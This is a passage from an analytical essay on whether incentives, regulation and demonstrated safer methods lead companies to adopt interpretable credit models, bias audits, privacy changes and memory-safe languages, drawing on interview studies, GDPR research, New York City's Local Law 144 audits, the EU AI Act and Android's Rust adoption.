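Companies have given somebody the job of explaining models, but this is weaker evidence of a change in design than it might seem. The practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed often used post-hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP, so a company could make this work routine and keep all its black boxes. The work may not be going well, either. The same paper concludes that industry still lacks a standard way to deal with the need for explanations. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build language-processing software and found low satisfaction with the available explanation methods.

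Priorities changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the timetable, which can leave time for only a superficial check for bias. Responsible AI work is understaffed, and leaders resist it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Even the senior people in charge of responsible AI often give new posts to product development. Some practitioners burn out, and others choose projects with better resources. Startups find the work even harder because they are trying to survive.

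The best evidence for the incentives view is that awareness of the problem has risen, yet the complaints in papers from 2024 and 2025 are much the same as those in papers from 2019. If engineers had neglected safer designs mainly because they didn't know about the problem, the rise in awareness should have made this work a higher priority.

But the review supports a rival explanation almost as well. More than 120 papers also report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do the work properly. In one study, data scientists trusted charts from an interpretability tool that they didn't fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behavior in a model. This fits Rudin's complaint about training. A supporter of the incentives view would reply that employers could pay for the training and mostly don't. Both explanations could be right, and counting papers can't show which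 shortage matters more.

### Four arguments that win budgets

Practitioners have had to find ways to get money from managers with other priorities. Deng and colleagues found four arguments or incentives that recur across the studies, each of which changes a different part of the adoption condition.

| What might persuade management | Effect on the adoption condition | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
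| The work takes less effort | Lowers C | A scorecard tool that fits the team's existing software |
| Long-term profit and reputation | Raises B and R | Fewer disputes with customers |
| Customer demand | Raises B | A partner bank wants a model it can read |
| Present or expected regulation | Raises pF | A bill would restrict black-box lending |

Lowering the effort is the least controversial of these. Practitioners want tools that fit the way they already work and show them what to do about a bad result. Academic researchers often test their tools in isolation, without a company's deadlines, so a method that works well in a paper may still take up several weeks of a team's time.

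Many practitioners appeal to long-term profit, but several studies warn against relying on that argument. Some companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and others kept only the ethical practices that suited the business. An engineer who wins approval for the scorecard by promising higher profits gives her manager a reason to drop it if profits fall.

Customer demand is a more concrete incentive. Two studies found that explainability work gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. Such demand should encourage this work at companies that sell models to banks or hospitals, because staff there have to answer for the results. It does little for loan applicants, who never see the lender's model.

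The fourth argument can work before any regulator can enforce anything. In many of the studies, the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money. A manager may reject a project when an engineer calls it the right thing to do, but approve it as preparation for a law. The argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, because managers there are used to spending money on legal risk.

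The expectation of a law could change a design even if the law never passes. In the original example, with no penalty, the scorecard was worth $50,000 less to the lender than the trees. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 40% chance that a new law will force it to replace a black box within a few years, at a cost of $150,000. The expected cost of keeping the trees is then $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 gap, so the lender builds the scorecard now. If the bill stalls and the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost is only $30,000, and the lender chooses the trees. If a legislature keeps threatening to act and never does, the effect will probably wear off.

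The studies mostly show that companies responded to expected rules by creating policies, jobs and budgets. They offer much less evidence that companies redesigned their models. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where rules already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided people who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and committees could become symbolic compliance.

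Including regulation on this list also narrows the disagreement with the legal view. Both sides can accept that a law matters when it changes what the firm stands to lose. They disagree about laws that barely change the firm's incentives, such as a duty that nobody enforces.

### What product managers do without a reward

If employers' incentives determine which practices people adopt, people should still adopt the easy ones and leave out those that need money or permission. Smith and colleagues tested a similar prediction by surveying 303 people who worked in product management and used generative AI. About 80% reported at least one responsible practice.

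| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of a model or its data | 38.3% |
| Using explainability methods | 30.4% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing the AI tools | 25.4% |
| Attacking the system to find weaknesses (red teaming) | 14.2% |

The more common practices are mostly ones that a person can do alone. Protecting privacy might only mean reading a supplier's terms of service. An audit or a red-teaming exercise requires other people's time, and usually a senior manager's approval. Training is an exception, since it is common but usually depends on the employer.

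Smith and colleagues then compared the practices with conditions at the respondents' companies. Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices they analysed. The two exceptions were protecting privacy and being open about data and models, which are easy enough for people to do anyway. This pattern fits the incentives view well.

However, committed leadership, written principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with all eight practices. The strongest link was between having a policy and red teaming, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe this as making red teaming about fourteen times more likely, which overstates the link, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of people with one did, roughly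 nine times the share. Only about 43 respondents reported red teaming, so the true odds ratio could be much higher or lower.

The respondents' complaints also fit the incentives view less well than the interviews do. When asked what made responsible use difficult, 77% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility means, and 37% chose a lack of incentives. Some of them might do more if someone told them what to do. But people can respond to incentives without noticing, and a company that wanted the work done would presumably have explained what the work involved.

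The survey can't settle this. A company that takes the subject seriously may at the same time write principles, train its staff and reward them, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. The answers were self-reported and collected at a single time, and Google funded the research. Only about half the respondents called themselves product managers, while nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. The survey covered practices but not whether any product changed as a result.

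### Committed people with little money

Researchers who study ordinary companies have trouble separating the effects of weak incentives from those of weak commitment, because many employees may not care much. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied a field where most people do care. They interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who were involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking.

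Commitment often wasn't enough. One participant was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and concluded that the work required spending time with the tool's future users. The fellowship funding the work provided no money, contacts or authority to do that. The participant lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished. Another had built an interpretable model for analysing companies' statements about modern slavery, but nobody had yet put it into use. A participant from a technology business said that "we still need to drive revenue first". According to an adviser, non-profits had a similar problem because their real customer is the donor, not the person they help.

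Some participants nevertheless built their convictions into the design. One organisation made a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no user accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity, and has a quick-exit button. Another team was making a screening tool for workers. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so that they could tell apart workers with similar names, but the developers decided that this would put the workers at too much risk.

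These are changes to the products themselves, which most of the other studies don't report. Both teams gave up useful information to make them. But each safeguard served the organisation's purpose in building the tool, whereas a lender's engineer who wants a readable model usually can't count on it serving the lender's purpose.

### How much the interviews can show

Most of the evidence in the larger review also comes from interviews, and hardly any comes from experiments. People who work on responsible AI told researchers that their employers gave them too little time and too few colleagues. They may well be right, but almost any specialist team might say the same. To show that companies treat this work unusually badly, a study would have to compare the budgets of responsible AI teams with those of teams such as security or accessibility.

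Researchers have done the least work on the people whose incentives matter most. Deng and colleagues note that most studies involve engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and they call for more research on executives, lawyers and procurement staff. The evidence about why managers refuse requests therefore comes largely from the people whose requests they refused.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft has an interest in how policymakers see the industry, which is a reason for some caution about the finding that companies have become more professional. The same interest makes the finding that companies neglect the work more credible, because that finding doesn't flatter them.

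A company could test the incentives view directly. It could give all its teams the training, then choose half of them at random and reward their managers for replacing black boxes with interpretable models of similar accuracy. After a year, it would compare how many models each half had replaced.

### The companies building the most advanced models

Most of the studies in the review concern predictive systems, such as credit models. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places researchers should study next. Their search ended in August 2025, before the events that led employees of these companies to sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

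Other writing about incentives at these companies is largely argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contends that managers put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that AI startups are under pressure to survive as well as to win the market, despite their high valuations. It proposes a legal requirement that the companies insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures, so an unsafe design would be a financial problem for the company as well as a matter of conscience for its engineers.

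*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety can be profitable if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation. But it expects fierce competition to distort companies' judgment of whether safety is profitable, and recommends that they coordinate their safety research. Neither paper studied the companies' staff.

The open letter gives some support to both, since even its most senior signatories said that competition kept them from slowing down alone. If so, reducing what a company's rivals can gain by going faster would achieve more than replacing its managers with more safety-minded ones.

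Outside evaluators may have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in other organisations to assess the risks of models before release, which Deng and colleagues see as a promising example. But they point out that an evaluator isn't truly independent when the company pays for the assessment, chooses what it covers and controls the terms.

### The advocates who came first

Critics of the incentives view can point out that some staff did responsible AI work before employers rewarded it. In the early studies, this work typically began with individuals who cared about it. Some developers found bias in their models by accident, and others started to check for it after talking with colleagues. People who documented their data and models usually did so on their own initiative and got little credit. Several recent studies have found that such documentation now counts towards some employees'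 performance targets.

Advocates also learned to make the work attractive to managers. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people inside companies whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs". According to Smith and colleagues' summary, these people spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, and presented their proposals as ways to make a better product. This looks a lot like Rudin's argument from engineering merit, though these advocates had moral reasons for making it.

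Employees can also apply pressure together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that employees can counterbalance a company's drive for growth and profit. Individual engineers may also have more room to act than they think. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on, but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were already making. For example, a developer makes an ethical decision when choosing which facts about an applicant go into a credit model.

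The order of events doesn't prove that the advocates caused what followed. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, around the time most large technology companies began to take up responsible AI, so companies might have created the new roles even if nobody had campaigned for them. Researchers are also more likely to hear about practices that survived. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees described tools that nobody maintained after the staff behind them left.

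Still, advocates can affect what a company does when its incentives change. Suppose a new law makes the lender's managers worry about their decision-tree model. If an engineer has already built a scorecard and tested it on past loans, the managers can adopt it within weeks, and they know roughly how much accuracy they would lose. If nobody has, the quickest response is to keep the decision-tree model and buy a tool that produces post-hoc explanations.

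## Do explanation, privacy and audit laws change designs?

For half a century, American lenders have had to explain why they deny credit, so lending provides the longest record of what firms do when the law requires explanations. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender that rejects an applicant must give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

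### How a scorecard produces reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't prescribe a type of model. The reasons must be specific and must describe factors the lender actually used, so the lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons probably won't help the applicant. In one method it accepts for finding the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

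On this invented scorecard, an applicant needs 130 points and has 75.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of card limits used | 20 | 38 | 18 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 34 | 4 | 40 |

The lender would report missed payments first and high card balances second. The industry calls these reasons "reason codes" because lenders keep them in numbered lists. The calculation takes four subtractions, and anyone with the scorecard can check it.

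Which reason comes first still depends on what the lender compares her with. If the lender measured her against the most points she could have scored, her short credit history would come first, with a shortfall of 50. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, or any other method that gives similar results. A readable model makes the reasons easy to calculate, but someone still has to choose the comparison.

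The method works because a scorecard adds up points for each factor, but in a boosted-tree model the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the model predicts a 12% chance of default for applicants with both a short credit history and high balances, and 4% for everyone else, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Fixing either problem would get a refused applicant her loan, so each seems responsible for the whole difference of 8 percentage points. SHAP would assign 4 percentage points to each, which is a reasonable convention, but the lender can't read those values off the model as it could with a scorecard.

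Reasons can also mislead an applicant if the model isn't monotonic, meaning that improving a factor can sometimes lower the score. The trees might have learned from a quirk in the data that people who use 30% of their card limits are riskier than people who use 40%. An applicant refused for high balances could pay them down from 40% to 30% and get a lower score. A lender that has to give reasons therefore has grounds to prefer a model that adds up separate factors, or at least one that is monotonic.

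### What lenders built

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, offers the clearest sign that the duty affected a design. It patented a way to train neural networks so that each factor can push the score in only one direction, and in 2018 it was promoting the resulting system, NeuroDecision, as machine learning that could produce reason codes. This constraint, which ordinary neural networks lack, makes NeuroDecision a safe design, though not an interpretable one.

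The Act did less to bring about the scorecard itself. The company now called FICO sold its first scorecard in 1958, 16 years before the Act. British lenders also came to rely on scorecards, though they had no equivalent duty to give reasons.

Nobody publishes a count of the models American lenders use, but some lenders clearly use models far larger than short scorecards. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, reported that its examiners had found credit-scoring models with more than a thousand inputs at some lenders. The examiners told lenders to test whether their methods for identifying the main reasons for a credit decision worked, which suggests that some had been sending out reasons without checking them.

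Other companies sell tools to explain such models. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested tools from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. They reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) that some tools reliably found the factors that mattered, but no tool was best on every test. A lender that chooses its tool well can therefore comply without a readable model, but an applicant cannot tell whether the lender chose well.

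Regulators' own researchers have taken the same approach. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (FCA, 2019) describes how staff of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England used boosted trees to predict which mortgage borrowers would fall behind. They applied an explanation algorithm to find what drove each prediction, then built a simpler model to display the results, while the trees still made the predictions. The researchers warned that such explanations may be only indicative and might not give consumers or regulators what they need. American lenders formally face a stricter standard because they must give the real reason, and an indicative reason may not be the real one.

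The CFPB tried to enforce that standard in May 2022, when it told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied even to lenders whose models didn't let them identify the reasons. Taken literally, this meant that lenders couldn't lawfully use a model if they couldn't find the real reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB later said that lenders couldn't pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was something else.

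The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents. In its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the conclusions of the documents it withdrew.

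Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and a refused applicant can still sue. But the CFPB also announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. In the adoption condition, this lowered p, the chance of a penalty, but not to zero, because state attorneys general and other federal agencies have overlapping powers. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing lenders' reasons before and after May 2025, but they would need access to the models as well as the letters.

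### Privacy law and what websites removed

Lenders keep their credit models on private servers, but anyone can check which outside companies a website contacts when its pages load. This makes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, easier to study. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

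Most websites run code from outside vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. This was a design change, because the sites had stopped running some of the vendors' code.

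The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

One explanation is that companies feared fines at first and then saw hardly any. The French regulator imposed the first large one, €50 million against Google, in January 2019, when most websites had already returned to their earlier practices. The possible fine (F) was enormous from the start, but websites may have lowered their estimate of the chance of being fined (p). The lasting effect in advertising, where websites had the most reason to expect an inspection, fits this explanation.

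Some websites may have had a more innocent reason, removing vendors while they checked their contracts and restoring them after arranging to ask visitors for consent. A count of vendors can't separate these cases or show how much data each vendor collected. The law could also have had a lasting effect even though vendor use returned to its old level, because use might otherwise have kept growing.

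Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. For example, if three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, the total is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If the shares shift to 60%, 25% and 15%, the total rises about 17%, to 0.445. They also found a 17% rise in the real market, largely because vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained market share. For a few months, fewer companies received a typical visitor's data, but the companies that lost access were mostly not the ones that already held the most data.

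Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found that websites the GDPR didn't cover also cut back on vendors. Anyone who used those sites as a comparison group would underestimate the law's effect.

Data from inside companies point to a more durable change. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. The EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. This is some of the best evidence that a privacy law changed what companies do, because it comes from usage records and has a comparison group. It doesn't show which data the firms stopped keeping, so a firm that deleted old server logs would look the same as one that stopped tracking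 its customers.

The GDPR also affected which products existed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and report that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

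That estimate leaves out any gains in privacy, a limitation stated in the paper. Google was also tightening its technical requirements for apps in 2018, which may have contributed to the exits. Still, the fall in new apps is a loss that a study of surviving products would miss. A developer who can't afford to comply may abandon an app instead of redesigning it, and researchers who examined only the remaining apps might conclude that the law had improved the average design.

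The most visible response to the GDPR was the consent pop-up. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined pop-ups from the five most popular suppliers on the 10,000 most visited websites in Britain. Only 11.8% met the researchers' minimum requirements, based on European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment, removing the refuse button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points. Many websites had designed their pop-ups to keep collecting data, which is close to symbolic compliance.

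### What the EU's highest court expects of an explanation

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this right requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

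The court held that the company had to give her a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The applicant with 75 points on the invented scorecard could get such an explanation. If she had missed no payments, she would have gained 45 points and reached 120, still below the pass mark of 130. If she had also used very little of her card limits, she would have reached 155 and passed. She would learn more from this than from the American reason codes, which would list the two problems but not show that fixing only one wouldn't be enough.

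A lender with a black-box model could produce the same kind of answer by changing the applicant's data and running the model again, so the ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a lender that simply sent the applicant the scorecard might fail the court's test. But the explanation has to describe what the company actually did, so a plausible account from an unreliable tool shouldn't pass.

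The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the model, which applicants can't do themselves. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that trade secrets override an applicant's right.

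The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The court had limited this workaround in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. No published study appears to have measured whether either ruling has changed credit bureaus' models.

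### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

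The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance to the next stage, the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. As the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out, employers don't have to act on the result.

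The law's supporters expected publicity to improve hiring tools, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would demand better ones. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find the audit information. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

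| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |

The students couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and the sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. A more important uncertainty is how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything.

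### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a résumé 25%, the law applies. It stops applying if the employer lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises the interview's to 40%, a change that leaves the software as it was and that applicants can't detect.

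Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer that publishes no audit may not use such a tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. It may also have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 90%, but if it covered 200, the rate would be 9%.

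The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The law changed how that company treated applicants, although the tools stayed the same.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer puts the chance of a year's fine at 1%, its expected cost is $5,475. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would cost it more, an expected $40,000, if doing so raised its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by two percentage points. These probabilities are invented, but auditors in a companion study told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

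That makes it hard to trust that the published results are representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors in the companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

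### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in a larger collection, which included every audit they could find up to November 2024 (116 audits in 44 reports). In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier result less sharply than it seems to, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count.

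Missing data made even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. For any group,

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. So the published ratio of 0.8 is compatible with either serious bias against women or an advantage for them.

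Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits that disclosed missing data could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They accept that the extreme case is unlikely, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do in ways nobody can check.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little data of its own. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit will usually find little bias, but it doesn't test the tool. Employers may also pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer's own applicants.

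If audits were leading to better tools, the results should improve from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and most didn't record whether the tool had changed. We can't tell from these reports whether any employer or software company fixed a biased tool because of the law.

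### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's information line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

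DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department hadn't used its own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 of those companies had published audits, and DCWP found them through the work of researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had made some effort to comply, while an employer that published nothing had little risk of being checked. This is the regulatory opportunism in Lambin and Raizonville's model, in which a regulator targets the firms that are easiest to inspect.

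DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so it can't know how widespread violations are.

Enforcement may become tougher anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to act more aggressively in general, under a commissioner who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission. All three accounts come from firms with services to sell. WilmerHale and DLA Piper advise employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, conducts bias audits.

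A change in state law could matter more than the city's fines. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. An employer whose tool has a low impact ratio may now have to show that the tool is necessary for the job and that a less discriminatory practice wouldn't work. This gives the employer a reason to fix the tool, which Local Law 144 doesn't, but also another reason not to publish the ratio.

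### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates design more directly than any of these laws. As adopted in 2024, it treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. A person must also be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

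The first of these duties probably doesn't require an interpretable model, though a lender could read it that way. The Act refers to "interpretation tools" as a way to help the person who oversees a system, so lawmakers seem to have expected some systems to need a post-hoc explanation. Regulators and courts will have to decide how accurate that explanation must be.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties won't change designs soon. They were originally due to apply to credit and hiring systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the amended law moves the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built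 into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Until then, researchers can observe only how companies prepare. Deng and colleagues found that expected regulation can prompt companies to write policies and hire staff, so some will have acted already. Others may have stopped preparing when the deadline moved. Researchers couldn't tell from either response whether the Act makes a lender replace its tree-based models with a scorecard.

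The Act's effect on designs could eventually be easier to see than Local Law 144's. Developers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, which would give researchers a partial list of who is covered. They must also describe each system's logic and main design choices in technical documents that authorities can demand. The public won't see most of those documents, but a regulator could count how many lenders use interpretable models and publish the total without exposing trade secrets. To learn what the Act changed, the regulator would need to make the first count before December 2027.

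## Does proof of a safer method change practice? Programming languages and web encryption

Lenders keep their models private, so nobody can count how many have switched to scorecards. Public records do exist for two other safe designs, memory-safe programming languages and web encryption. Memory-safe languages prevent a common class of security flaw, and Google has published figures going back to 2019 on such flaws in Android. Web encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering a page on its way to the visitor, and browsers record how often websites use it. In both cases, engineers knew of the safer method for years before most adopted it.

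### How a compiler catches a memory error

A running program takes pieces of the computer's memory and frees them for reuse when it has finished with them. In an error called use-after-free, the program keeps the address of memory it has freed and later reads or writes there. Suppose a lender's website frees one applicant's record and then stores another applicant's record in the same place. Code that still uses the old address could show the first applicant the second one's finances. An attacker who can control what goes into the freed memory may be able to take over the program.

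In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems, programmers have to avoid this error themselves. Java and Kotlin prevent it with a garbage collector, which frees memory only once no part of the program can reach it. But garbage collection uses processing time at moments the programmer can't fully control, so engineers rarely choose these languages for the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, doesn't need a garbage collector. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's code into a working program, checks for the error before the program runs.

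Under Rust's ownership rules, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner has finished with it. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but the reference can't outlast the value. This short program breaks the rule:

```
let record = load_applicant();
let balance = &record.balance;
drop(record);
println!("{}", balance);
```

The second line borrows the applicant's balance, the third frees the whole record, and the fourth prints the balance. The compiler rejects the program because the third line would free memory that the fourth line reads.

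Another rule stops one part of a program from changing a value while another part holds a reference to it, which prevents a subtler version of the same error. For example, when a program adds an item to a full list, it may have to move the list to a larger space, and any address that pointed into the old list then points to freed memory.

These rules take engineers some time to follow, since the compiler also rejects some programs that would have worked. Engineers can't follow the rules at all for certain jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. For those, they can mark a block of code "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves, so reviewers at least know where to look.

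### What happened to Android's vulnerabilities

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google (2024) attributes the decision to the rising cost and complexity of dealing with memory errors, so the team made the choice on engineering merit. Vulnerabilities caused by such errors then fell sharply.

| Year | Vulnerabilities from memory errors | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
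|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | under 20% |

Google projected the 2024 number from 27 cases counted by September. The 2025 share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which Google published shortly before the end of the year.

Android's total number of reported vulnerabilities at first stayed at around 20 a month, from 2019 to 2022, so people were finding more flaws of other types as memory errors became rarer. But memory errors tend to be the most dangerous. Google (2022) reports that they made up 36% of that year's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones, and 78% of those that attackers were known to have exploited over the previous few years.

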